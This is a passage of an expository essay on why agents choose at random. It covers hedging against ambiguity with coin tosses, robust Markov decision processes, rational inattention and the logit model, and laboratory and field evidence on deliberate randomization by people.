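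An agent that always tosses again wastes time, but the coin remains fair. Overriding only some of the results does more damage. With a prize of 2 on black, a fixed bet on black has a higher guarantee than a fixed bet on red, so an agent that can reconsider will switch to black whenever the hedging policy draws red. It then bets on black every time, and its guarantee falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

The problem also arises when the odds are known. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, give the example of a manager who has to pick one of five projects with known odds. Her risk score is the squared shortfall below the average result minus the average result, so lower is better. The best single project, project 2, scores −0.53. A draw that picks project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% scores −0.69. But project 1 on its own scores −0.52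 and project 4 scores 1.13, so whichever one comes up, the manager would rather switch to project 2. The same temptation can arise whenever a mixture is worth more than each of the options in it.

Delage and colleagues suggest letting a third party make the random draw, signing a contract with a penalty for deviating, or announcing the policy in advance so that the manager's reputation is at stake. Kuzmics and colleagues used such a commitment device in some versions of their experiment. Participants could choose to bet according to a coin that a third party would toss after the balls had been drawn, and the experimenters would then place the bet for them. This also fixes the order of moves, since the draw from the urn can't depend on a coin tossed later. But tossing the coin later makes outside enforcement more necessary, because anyone who had seen the ball would want to switch to its color.

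A different reply is that a rational agent should not need to be held to its own plan. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its plan after learning something new. *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger, 2015) shows that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty resolves, though it may still strictly prefer some randomizing afterwards. Roughly, if the agent knows it will value each bet at 0.3 after the toss, it should also value the toss at 0.3 to be consistent. On this view, the agent that paid for an early toss was wrong to value the toss at 0.5.

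The agent could answer that the bet on red is half of a plan that wins half the time whatever the urn holds. It would then keep to the coin's result because of what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. This means giving up consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, observe that ambiguity-averse people generally have to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. They had people choose before and after a signal about an urn with three colors, and found that most ambiguity-averse participants violated at least one of the two principles. These participants were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. The experiment used a signal about an urn rather than a coin toss, but the result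 suggests that ambiguity-averse people tend to judge their options afresh, which makes it hard to stick to an early coin toss.

Delage and colleagues accept that some people will see the inconsistency as a reason to reject any criterion that rewards randomizing. They answer that many practitioners use such criteria anyway, and lose performance by their own standard if they ignore random policies. This is fair, but it doesn't justify the criteria, and only someone who can carry out the random draw gets the gain.

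### Decisions made in sequence

The same questions come up when an agent acts many times. In a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, those probabilities are ambiguous. The agent knows only that they lie in some set, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward.

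Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) construct the set from past observations. They compute a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, then find the policy that does best in the worst case over that region. With at least 95% confidence, the policy will do no worse in practice than that worst case.

The shape of this set determines whether the agent should randomize. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) distinguishes two common shapes. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, Nature picks the worst probabilities separately for each state-action pair, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. In an s-rectangular set, Nature still picks separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked, and sometimes every optimal policy is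 random.

An example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows why, and is really our urn played over and over. There is a starting state, a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays 0, and from either of these the agent returns to the start. At the start there are two actions. The first leads to the good state with probability p, the second with probability 1 − p. Let future rewards lose 10% of their value per step. If the agent reaches the good state with probability q each time, its total value v satisfies

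v = 0.9q + 0.81v

because it arrives one step later and is back at the start after two. So v is about 4.74q, and the guarantee depends on how low Nature can push q. Here is what a fixed action and a fresh coin toss at every visit guarantee, for three kinds of set:

| What Nature can choose | Always the same action | Coin at every visit |
|---|---|---|
| One p for both actions, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.42 | 2.37 |
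| A separate chance of success for each action, each from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Separate chances that start at 0.5, with changes of at most 0.2 in total | 1.42 | 1.89 |

In the first row, whatever hurts one action helps the other, so the coin keeps q at one half. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, each fixed action would guarantee nothing, but the coin would still guarantee 2.37.

In the second row, Nature can give both actions a 0.3 chance of success, as if red and black were bets on two different urns. Nature does not need to see the coin flip, because the same choice is worst for both actions. So randomizing can fail to protect against ambiguity even when the flip is secret and happens at the right time.

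The third row is a simple version of the sets for which Ho and colleagues develop their algorithms, where all the actions in a state share one budget for deviations. Nature can lower one action's chance of success by 0.2 or split that amount between the two actions. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, each 0.1 reduction in one action's chance lowers q by only 0.05, so q can't fall below 0.4.

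The order of moves also matters here. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that s-rectangular models assume Nature cannot observe the agent's last action, and that papers often leave this assumption unstated. If Nature could observe that action in the first row of the table, it would set p to 0.3 after the first action and 0.7 after the second, and the coin's guarantee would fall to 1.42.

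Nature might also be free to change p between visits, after seeing the agent's past actions. A fresh toss at every visit still guarantees 2.37, because past actions don't help Nature predict the next one. If the agent instead tosses once at the beginning and repeats that action forever, only the first visit is safe. After that, Nature can predict the action and hold q at 0.3, which lowers the guarantee to 1.60. If p were fixed from the start, one toss would do as well as many in expected value.

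Randomizing is not always worthwhile when actions are linked. Suilen and colleagues give a set in which one action's chance of reaching a particular state is always twice the other's. If the agent wants to reach that state and nothing else differs, the first action is better under every prior, so the agent should take it. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) mentions a result by Li and Shapiro that, in certain robust problems, ties the existence of optimal deterministic policies to saddle points. A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for the agent and one for Nature, from which neither gains by moving alone. The single urn has one when the prize on black is 2.4. If the agent bets on black, Nature does best to set p to 0.7, and at that value black is still the better bet. With equal prizes, no such pair of fixed choices exists,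 because whichever color the agent bets on, Nature will move p against it, and the agent will then do better by switching colors.

Ho and colleagues report that much of the theory and many of the applications use (s,a)-rectangular sets. This makes sense computationally, because for sets of arbitrary shape even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. But anyone who picks an (s,a)-rectangular set for convenience has already assumed that randomizing is useless, so a deterministic recommendation from such a model is no evidence against a random policy. It would be better to ask whether the actions share an unknown. If two drugs have uncertain effects because each was tested in its own small trial, both could turn out worse than expected. If instead one works on bacterial infections and the other on viral ones, and the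 doctor can't tell which the patient has, the errors offset each other and the second row of the table is the wrong model.

Even then, the doctor may not want to randomize. Grand-Clément points out that random policies are hard to explain in fields such as healthcare, because part of the decision depends on a random number generator.

### Spreading the damage, with or without a coin

Delage and colleagues find that when the probabilities are known, a random decision can't reduce risk under many standard risk measures, although it can under a few, like the one the manager used above. But they prove that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, a random policy beats every deterministic one in at least one decision problem.

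Their proof uses an urn with many colors in unknown proportions. The player names a color, loses $1 if a ball of that color is drawn, and wins $1 otherwise. Every ball could be the same color, so a player who settles on one color is certain to lose in the worst case. If there are ten colors and the player picks one at random, the chance of losing is one in ten, whatever the urn holds. With enough colors, that chance becomes so small that picking at random is better than a certain loss under any of these risk measures. The proof shows only that such problems exist, not that they are common. Delage and colleagues list vehicle routing and appointment scheduling among the problems that might benefit from randomizing, but leave testing this to future work.

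The theorem also assumes that the randomizing device is independent of everything uncertain under every prior, and that the decision maker is indifferent between letting a coin pick which color to bet on from an unknown urn and betting on an urn with known even odds. In Saito's terms, such a decision maker has δ = 1. For one with δ = 0, choosing randomly among ten colors is as bad as choosing any fixed color.

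They also return to the five projects, this time with ambiguous odds. An adversary can shift the probabilities of success, but it has one limited budget for all the projects. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million, while a random draw between projects 3, 4 and 5, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, has a worst-case expected value of $1.48 million. The adversary can use its whole budget on any one of these three projects and make it lose money for certain, but if the manager draws at random, this hurts her only when she gets that project, which happens less than half the time.

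Randomizing also adds nothing if the agent can divide its stake. An agent that puts half its money on red and half on black gets 0.5 whichever ball is drawn, while betting it all on a color chosen by coin toss would return either 0 or 1. The agent also doesn't have to trust the coin or follow through on a result it dislikes. Delage and colleagues prove more generally that if every blend of two available decisions is also available, and the risk measure never penalizes blending, a random choice can't improve on the best deterministic one. Randomizing is useful when the options are indivisible, such as when a manager can fund only one project.

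### What a protective draw needs

For a random draw to protect an agent against ambiguity, several things have to be true of the situation, and having high entropy is not one of them:

- Whatever determines the outcome must not respond to the draw. It may respond to the policy. The dealer doesn't have to see the coin to defeat it, either. If the agent uses a computer's random number generator and he can predict its output, he can fill the urn to match.
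- The actions must do badly under different priors. If one prior is the worst for all of them, mixing only averages the bad results.
- The agent, or someone acting for it, must carry out the result of the first draw, including when it is the less attractive action.
- If the environment can adapt to what the agent has done before, the agent needs a fresh draw each time.
- No single action, and no way of splitting the stake, may already guarantee as much as the draw does.

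The probabilities also have to be right. With a prize of 2 on black, a fair coin guarantees 0.65, less than the 0.67 from betting on red two times in three. A coin with a 90% chance of red guarantees only 0.41, worse than always betting on black, even though the agent is hedging against real ambiguity and the coin meets every condition about timing and commitment.

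## How costly attention makes choices random

An agent that chooses randomly because attention is costly is not trying to protect itself, so none of these conditions apply to it. Rational inattention is the theory of such agents. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the recent literature on it.

The economist Christopher Sims started this line of work in 1998, and most early models were about choosing quantities, such as how much to save. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the theory to choices among a few separate actions. In one of their examples, a firm decides how long to interview job candidates and what to ask, then hires whoever seems best. Two identical firms with the same candidates may hire different people because their interviews happened to go differently.

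### Choosing how closely to look

In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It starts with a prior, a single probability for each state of the world.
2. It chooses what kind of signal to receive, meaning how likely each signal is in each state. It may choose any signal at all, including one that is precise about one thing and useless about everything else.
3. It pays λ for each unit of mutual information between the signal and the state. This is the average amount by which the signal reduces the entropy of its beliefs.
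4. It sees the signal, updates its beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

In the last step, the agent always responds to the same signal with the same action, except perhaps when breaking a tie. Its choices look random only to someone who knows the state but hasn't seen the signal.

In the urn example, suppose someone has already drawn the ball and put it under dark glass. A correct bet pays 1, and the agent thinks red and black are equally likely. The state is now the color of this ball, and the agent can peer at the ball for as long as it likes.

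Matějka and McKay base the cost of attention on mutual information because it is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask. One question settles the color of the ball, which is one bit of information. Fractions of a question make sense only as an average over many bets that the agent handles together, so the measure is less suited to a single quick glance.

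Under this charge, the agent never wants two different signals that lead to the same action. Suppose it wants to win 73% of its bets. It could see the ball clearly 46% of the time and guess otherwise, which takes 0.46 bits per bet. Or it could see every ball dimly, well enough to pick the right color 73% of the time, which takes only 0.16 bits. The occasional clear looks take more bits because the agent also learns whether it is certain or guessing, which it never uses. The best signal is therefore a recommendation to take one of the actions, and the charge depends only on how closely the agent's actions follow the state.

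### Deriving the choice probabilities

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, g(s) for the prior, and u(a,s) for the payoff. The agent's overall probability of taking action a is π(a) = Σ g(s) π(a|s). The agent then maximizes

Σ g(s) Σ π(a|s) u(a,s) − λ Σ g(s) Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s)/π(a)]

where the outer sums run over states and the inner ones over actions. The first part is the expected payoff and the second is the information cost.

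Consider a small increase in π(a|s). Per unit of prior probability, it raises the expected payoff by u(a,s) and the cost by λ ln [π(a|s)/π(a)]. (Differentiating also produces a +1 and a −1, which cancel.) The extra probability has to come from other actions in the same state. At the optimum no such shift can help, so the net gain must be the same number, m(s), for every action that the agent uses:

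u(a,s) − λ ln [π(a|s)/π(a)] = m(s)

Solving for π(a|s) and making the probabilities in each state add up to one gives

π(a|s) = π(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ π(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ)

This formula is the generalized logit, a softmax policy with β = 1/λ whose reference policy is the agent's overall choice frequencies. If the prior treats all the actions alike, those frequencies are equal and the formula becomes the ordinary multinomial logit, perhaps the most widely used model of discrete choice. If λ is zero, the agent takes the best action in every state.

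The formula doesn't yet give the whole answer, because π(a) depends on π(a|s). To find it, Matějka and McKay substitute the formula back into the agent's problem. The agent then has to choose only the overall frequencies π(a), so as to maximize

Σ g(s) λ ln Σ π(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ)

which is its expected payoff after the information cost.

### A dim view of the ball

With an even prior and λ = 1, the agent bets on the right color with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. Its bet carries 0.11 nats (0.16 bits) of information about the color, so its expected payoff after subtracting the attention cost is 0.731 − 0.11 = 0.62. Betting without looking would yield 0.50, and learning the color for certain would yield only 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

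This agent would pay up to 0.10 for cleaner glass that halved λ, and up to 0.38 to see the ball clearly without effort. It would pay nothing for a coin to toss, because when the ball looks red, a bet on red wins 73% of the time and a bet chosen by coin toss wins 50%.

The agent looks less when it starts out more certain. If its prior for red is 0.6, it bets on red 72% of the time overall and 48% of the time when the ball is black. Whichever color it bets on, it is again 73.1% sure of being right. In this model, the cost of attention determines how sure the agent wants to be, and the prior determines how much it must look to become that sure. If the prior for red is above 0.731, the agent doesn't look and always bets on red, so costly attention can also produce a policy with no entropy.

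Larger prizes make the inattentive agent more accurate. Multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as dividing λ by five, and the agent then bets correctly 99.3% of the time. The hedger, who has no way to learn about the original urn, flips a fair coin however large the prizes are, as long as they are equal. If only the prize on black rises, to 2, the inattentive agent bets on black 71% of the time overall, while the hedger bets on red two times in three. If both are offered a sure payment of 0.55 instead, the hedger takes it, but the inattentive agent turns it down because looking and betting is worth 0.62.

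### What the bet reveals about the ball

With equal prizes and an even prior, both agents bet on red half the time, so both policies have one bit of entropy. This entropy splits into two parts:

H(A) = I(A;S) + H(A|S)

Here A is the action, S is the state, I(A;S) is the mutual information between them, and H(A|S) is the entropy that remains in the action once we know the state. In bits, for several agents that might be betting on the ball:

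| Agent | Total entropy | Information about the color | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger tossing a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inattentive, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Inattentive, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Sees the ball clearly | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin protects the hedger only if it is independent of the ball, so the hedger's bets carry no information about the color. For the inattentive agent, the attention cost rises with every bit of dependence between its bets and the ball. An agent that sees the ball clearly has a deterministic policy, but someone who only counts its bets would find them as random as the coin.

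An observer who knows the color of each ball can therefore check how often the agent's bets are correct. If the agent is right 73% of the time, its accuracy differs from a coin's 50% by two standard errors after about 20 bets. With λ = 10, the agent is right only 52.5% of the time, and the same test takes about 1,600 bets. This method therefore makes it hard to tell an agent that barely looks from one that hedges. An agent can also hedge and limit its attention at the same time, as in models that combine ambiguity with attention costs.

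The difference would be larger if the observer could also see the signal. The inattentive agent's action has no entropy once its signal is known, while the hedger's action still has one bit of entropy even if the observer knows everything the hedger has seen except the coin flip.

### When the agent knows the answer but slips

An agent may know which action is best and still make mistakes in carrying it out. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000; final version published in 2002) models an agent that has to make an effort to avoid such mistakes. Economists call the cost of this effort a control cost. With a suitable control cost, the agent's choice probabilities again follow the multinomial logit.

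*Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) illustrates the idea with packing a suitcase. Checking again makes you less likely to leave something behind, and a long trip abroad deserves more checking than one night away. The paper's model penalizes the agent in proportion to how far its policy's entropy falls below the maximum. This shortfall equals the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy that gives every action equal probability.

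Suppose the agent knows the ball is red, but the buttons for red and black are small and close together. Without effort it hits each half the time. At a price of 1 per unit of divergence, here is what different levels of care are worth:

| Chance of pressing red | Expected payoff | Cost of precision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
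| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

As the chance r of pressing red rises, the payoff increases at a constant rate of 1. The cost increases at the rate ln [r/(1 − r)], which reaches 1 at r = 0.731 and grows without limit as r approaches 1. However large the prize, raising r therefore adds more cost than payoff once r is close enough to 1. This is why Steverson and colleagues find that the agent never rules out an available action.

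Always pressing red is worth 0.31 and always pressing black is worth −0.69, but a mixture of the two is worth 0.62. Since the mixture is better than either pure policy, Icard's condition for randomizing to be useless doesn't hold here either. But if pressing the right button took no effort, the agent would always press red and get 1.

Someone who sees only the balls and the bets can't tell whether the agent pressed the wrong button by accident or didn't see the ball clearly, because the probabilities are the same in both cases. They could ask the agent what color it thinks the ball is. An agent that sees the ball clearly but sometimes presses the wrong button will answer correctly even when it has just done so.

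*Rational Imprecision* traces the cost of precision to physics, since reducing entropy takes a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, far too little for anyone to notice, so it can't explain a badly packed suitcase. The cost more plausibly comes from the time and effort of checking, but then it need not be proportional to entropy.

In *Logit price dynamics*, Costain and Nakov (2018) measure the cost in managers' time. The firms in their model have all the information they need to set the best price, but working it out precisely takes time. The model fits several facts about retail prices, such as the mixture of very small and very large price changes. In the fitted model, firms spend about 0.9% of revenue on making decisions and lose another 0.5% because their prices aren't the best ones. Costain and Nakov also cite a laboratory experiment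 by Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, in which players changed their settings less often and less accurately than they should have given what they already knew, so lack of information can't explain all of the noise in their choices.

### Stopping a search early

A planner may have too many actions to evaluate, like the person with the pile of straws. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, describe such an agent as starting from a default policy ρ and choosing the policy π that maximizes

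Σ π(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖ρ)

The solution is the softmax policy around ρ.

Ortega and colleagues give a sampling algorithm that produces this policy without comparing all the actions. Let U* be the highest utility available. The planner then

1. draws an action a from the reference policy
2. evaluates it, and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*))
3. starts again if it did not accept.

The chance that any one round ends with action a is ρ(a) exp(β(U(a) − U*)). The factor containing U* is the same for every action, so the accepted actions follow the softmax policy exactly.

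Suppose there are 1,000 actions, one with utility 1 and the others with utility 0, and the reference policy gives them equal weight:

| β | Average number of draws | Chance of choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 129 | 13% |
| 10 | 957 | 96% |

The average number of draws equals the best action's probability under the planner divided by its probability under the reference. An impatient planner's choices are random because it usually stops drawing before it finds a good action.

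Ortega and colleagues point out that the planner can't improve on its random policy by always taking the most probable action, because that would violate the limit on information processing. The planner doesn't know which action is most probable until it has searched for it. In the example with β = 5, the softmax policy's divergence from the reference is 0.5, while always taking the best action would raise it to ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

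The KL divergence is only a rough measure of how long a search takes, though. If the planner accepts only actions from some satisfactory set, the divergence is exactly the logarithm of the average number of draws. With the softmax rule at β = 5, that logarithm is 4.9, almost ten times the divergence. The divergence averages over all the actions the search might end on, but the length of the search depends on the action whose probability the policy raises most. If each draw carried the same penalty, the planner would do better to set a threshold and take the first action above it. Its choices would still be random, but they would not follow the softmax formula.

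### Where the reference policy comes from

Ortega and Braun's planner is given its reference policy, whereas a rationally inattentive agent in effect chooses its own, because its reference policy is how often it chooses each action overall. This difference changes which actions the agent will ever take.

A softmax agent sometimes takes a bet on red with a fee if its fixed reference policy includes that bet. A rationally inattentive agent never does, because switching to the same bet without the fee requires no extra learning. So an agent that avoids the bet with the fee may be either a hedger or rationally inattentive.

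The ordinary logit and rational inattention also treat duplicate actions differently. In an example by Gérard Debreu, a traveler takes the train half the time and the bus half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in color. The ordinary logit predicts that the traveler will now take the train only a third of the time, which is absurd. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveler who knows the buses are equivalent treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

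Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 only in an unlikely state. The agent may always take the sure payment without gathering information about the state. Now add a gamble that pays a large sum in the likely state and loses as much in the unlikely one. Information about the state becomes worth gathering, and when it points to the unlikely state, the agent may take the bet it used to ignore. By contrast, when the reference policy and payoffs are fixed, a new option can only take probability away from the existing ones.

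Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, connects the two kinds of reference policy. Someone choosing health insurance may not know what each plan covers, and may also not know what illnesses lie ahead. Engh charges separately for these two kinds of learning and gets a softmax policy with the reference weights

φ(a)^η × π(a)^(1 − η)

where φ(a) is how often the person comes across option a, and η is the cost of identifying the options relative to the cost of learning the state. If η is zero, the formula is Matějka and McKay's, and if η is one, it is a softmax around a fixed reference. For any η above zero, the agent sometimes ends up with an option that is worse in every state. It doesn't choose such an option knowingly. To return to the urn, it might take the bet with the fee because it hasn't read the small print.

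Engh also shows how to estimate η when a new product enters the market. If people still come across two older products in the same proportion as before, the log odds between the two in any given state should change by (1 − η) times the change in their overall log odds. The model is wrong if different states or pairs of products give different values of η.

### Does a cost of attention explain anything?

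If we can choose the cost of attention to fit whatever an agent does, saying that attention was costly explains very little. Recent work makes the theory even more flexible. For example, *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) and *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) let the cost of information vary instead of using one λ for everybody.

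Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove a strong version of this objection. Suppose we know an agent's information costs exactly but not its utilities, and we observe how often it takes each action in each state, for one set of options. For any pattern that is feasible at a finite cost, some utility function makes a pattern arbitrarily close to it optimal. Knowing the information costs alone therefore lets us rule out almost none of the feasible patterns.

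But the same paper also finds that, for a broad class of smooth cost functions, the agent's behavior with one set of options often determines its behavior with every smaller set. With mutual information it is easy to see why. The generalized logit implies that

u(a,s) − u(b,s) = λ ln [π(a|s)/π(a)] − λ ln [π(b|s)/π(b)]

for any two actions that the agent uses. If we know λ, its choices from the full set reveal the differences between its payoffs, and we can then work out what it should do when some of the options are no longer available. Those predictions can be wrong.

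An experimenter who pays in money can also take the utilities as roughly known. An agent that is right 73.1% of the time for a prize of 1 must have λ = 1, so it should be right 88% of the time for a prize of 2. If it is still right only 73% of the time, the model with a fixed λ has failed. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test that identifies which patterns of mistakes could come from optimal but costly learning, without assuming a particular cost function. For instance, an agent that wins only 40% of its bets on red can't be responding optimally to its signals, because it would have won 60% of those bets by choosing black instead.

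These replies seem enough to defend the general idea of costly attention, but using mutual information as the measure of cost needs separate evidence, which Dean and Neligh, among others, have sought in experiments. Lipnowski and Ravid list several other cost functions, including one that can make some pairs of states harder to tell apart than others, and *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (2019) allows an even wider class. Many of these cost functions would not give the softmax formula. Under all of them, if the cost of learning or computation falls far enough, the agent stops making mistakes that lower its payoff.

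It would also help to measure the cost directly instead of inferring it from the mistakes. Costain and Nakov's figure of 0.9% of revenue is a claim about how much time managers spend setting prices, which researchers could check by watching them work.

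## What experiments show about why people choose at random

Many people randomize on purpose even when they know all the odds, so ambiguity can explain only part of the randomness in human choices. Costly attention explains another part, the errors that people would rather not make.

### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015; journal version 2017) asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries with known odds. In one part, each question came up several times without warning, with other questions in between. In a later part, the students answered the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen answer from the two parts, so the students could not build up a varied collection of bets.

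71% of the students gave different answers to at least one question that they were asked three times in a row, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart. Someone whose tastes drift, or who misjudges a lottery, has little reason to change their answer within seconds. A later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), adds that the students thought for a long time the first time they saw one of these questions and hardly at all the next two times, as if they were carrying out a plan.

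In one of the spaced-out repeats, the students could also pay five cents to have a computer flip a fair coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility should refuse to pay even this small fee, because the coin flip is never worth more than the better lottery.

Nearly all the switching happened in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. No student switched between 98 tokens for sure and 103 tokens for sure (a token was worth five cents). But 48% switched within a row when one lottery paid 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 otherwise, and the other paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. The average payoffs differ by 7.25 tokens in the second question and only 5 in the first, so low stakes alone don't explain the switching. Half of a separate group still varied their answers to a question with stakes ten times higher.

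In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had switched within a row said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that tastes stay fixed while a person answers the same question three times. If tastes changed from one second to the next, the switching could still be involuntary, though it would be odd that so many students described it as intentional.

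### Vouchers and university places

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, found similar behavior with shop vouchers. They had 69 students in Berlin choose twice between a €19 Starbucks voucher and a package of Starbucks and Amazon vouchers worth €24. The first choice counted with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. 28% picked a different prize the second time. In a control group that chose only once, 81% chose the package, but only 64% of those who chose twice picked it the second time. If tastes merely fluctuated, these two figures should have been about the same.

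In another experiment, the prizes were a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher. 28% of students mixed between them when they could do so only by answering twice and giving different answers, while 53% chose a lottery when the answer sheet listed the same lotteries as options.

German university admissions provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Applicants for medicine and a few other subjects submit several rankings of universities at once for successive rounds of admission. Among 224,016 first-time applicants, 64% submitted rankings that differed, but many had strategic reasons to. Dwenger and colleagues therefore narrowed the data to 8,508 applicants with excellent grades, who had no such reason and for whom both of the rankings compared were likely to matter. Even in this group, 14% submitted contradictory rankings.

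These contradictions could keep applicants from getting their first choice. In the years with enough data, 66% of the applicants who contradicted themselves got it, while 87% would have if they had submitted the same ranking twice. Both figures treat an applicant's ranking for the last round as what they really wanted. Some may have misunderstood a complicated system, but Dwenger and colleagues' 2018 journal version adds a survey of applicants which confirms that the choice of a random allocation is intentional.

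Their explanation is that some people are averse to responsibility. They feel regret if a choice they made turns out badly, but if they left it to a coin, they can blame the coin. This gives them a reason to randomize on purpose even when it doesn't provide a better guarantee.

### A theory of deliberate mixing

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in *Deliberately Stochastic*, offer a theory in which people do mix for a better guarantee, but the doubt is about their own tastes. As Agranov and Ortoleva set it out, the agent has a set W of utility functions for money and values a lottery p at

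V(p) = min v⁻¹(E_p[v]), taken over all v in W

Here v⁻¹(E_p[v]) is the certainty equivalent of the lottery, the sure amount that is as good as the lottery under v. The agent chooses the mixture of the available lotteries that has the highest V.

Suppose lottery A pays $30 with probability 1/2, and lottery B pays $130 with probability 1/4. The agent has two utility functions in mind. One suits a person with a $10 bill due today, for whom the first $10 count double. The other suits a person with little use for large sums, for whom each dollar above $30 counts only a tenth. The certainty equivalents are:

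| Choice | With a bill due | With little use for large sums | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | $15.00 | $10.00 |
| B | $25.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Fair coin between A and B | $17.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| A with probability 3/4 | $13.75 | $13.75 | $13.75 |

The agent therefore prefers either mixture to A or B alone. If an experimenter asks this question three times and pays for one answer chosen at random, the agent does best by choosing A twice and B once. This agent takes the minimum over utility functions, rather than over priors like the maxmin agent with the urn, so it wants to mix even when it knows all the odds.

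The theory also predicts that people who mix will tend to violate expected utility in the way the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people take a sure prize over a larger but risky one, then choose the larger prize when both become proportionally less likely. In the theory, caution lowers the value of risky options only, because a sure $10 is worth $10 under every utility function. Among the students in Los Angeles, switching was correlated with Allais's pattern.

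The theory may not fit how people choose between losses. Agranov and Ortoleva mention early results in which the same people who like randomizing over gains dislike it over losses. In the theory, a mixture is never worth less than its worse option, so an agent who is indifferent between two losses should not mind a coin flip between them.

### Indifference and indecision

A person might also choose at random because they don't care which option they get, or because they can't compare the options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, show how choice frequencies can distinguish these two reasons. Suppose you choose at random between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday. If you are indifferent, adding a small voucher to the mountain holiday should make you choose it every time. If you still choose at random, but always take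 the mountain holiday with the voucher over the same holiday without it, you can't be indifferent. More plausibly, your preferences are incomplete, meaning you rank some pairs of options but not others.

Passing this test does not prove indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of someone who picks x over y 99% of the time. This person could formally be indifferent and break ties very unevenly, but it is more natural to think that they prefer x and occasionally slip.

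Indifference explains little of the students' behavior in Los Angeles, since an indifferent student has no reason to pay five cents for a coin flip. Incomplete preferences are harder to separate from the theory of deliberate mixing, because the agent's several utility functions can also represent indecision. Agranov and Ortoleva note that economists have derived such cautious preferences both from complete preferences that violate expected utility and by completing incomplete ones.

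Newer studies disagree about why people mix. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, reproduced the switching between repeated lotteries and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explains it. People randomized more when salient attributes of the lotteries, such as their chances of extreme outcomes, conflicted. This is consistent with people finding each lottery good in a different way. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations and attributes most mixing to stochastic choice, with only small shares due to a settled taste for mixtures and to incomplete preferences. It therefore seems safer to conclude that some people mix deliberately than to say why.

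### Do people use a coin against ambiguity?

If people choose at random to protect themselves against ambiguity, those who avoid the unknown urn should like having a coin flip determine their color. *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (Dominiak and Schnedler 2009; journal version 2011) tested this with 90 participants in Mannheim. The researchers used a known urn, an unknown urn and a coin that a participant supplied, and they measured the value of each bet by offering a series of rising sure payments in its place. In one bet, a coin flip determined which of the unknown urn's two colors the participant bet on.

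Of the 88 participants with consistent answers, 48 were averse to ambiguity. Only 10 of these 48 valued the coin bet above a bet on either color, while 14 valued it below both and 24 were neutral. A winning bet paid ten cents, so some people may not have thought hard, but more than half of the 88 still showed ambiguity aversion at those stakes.

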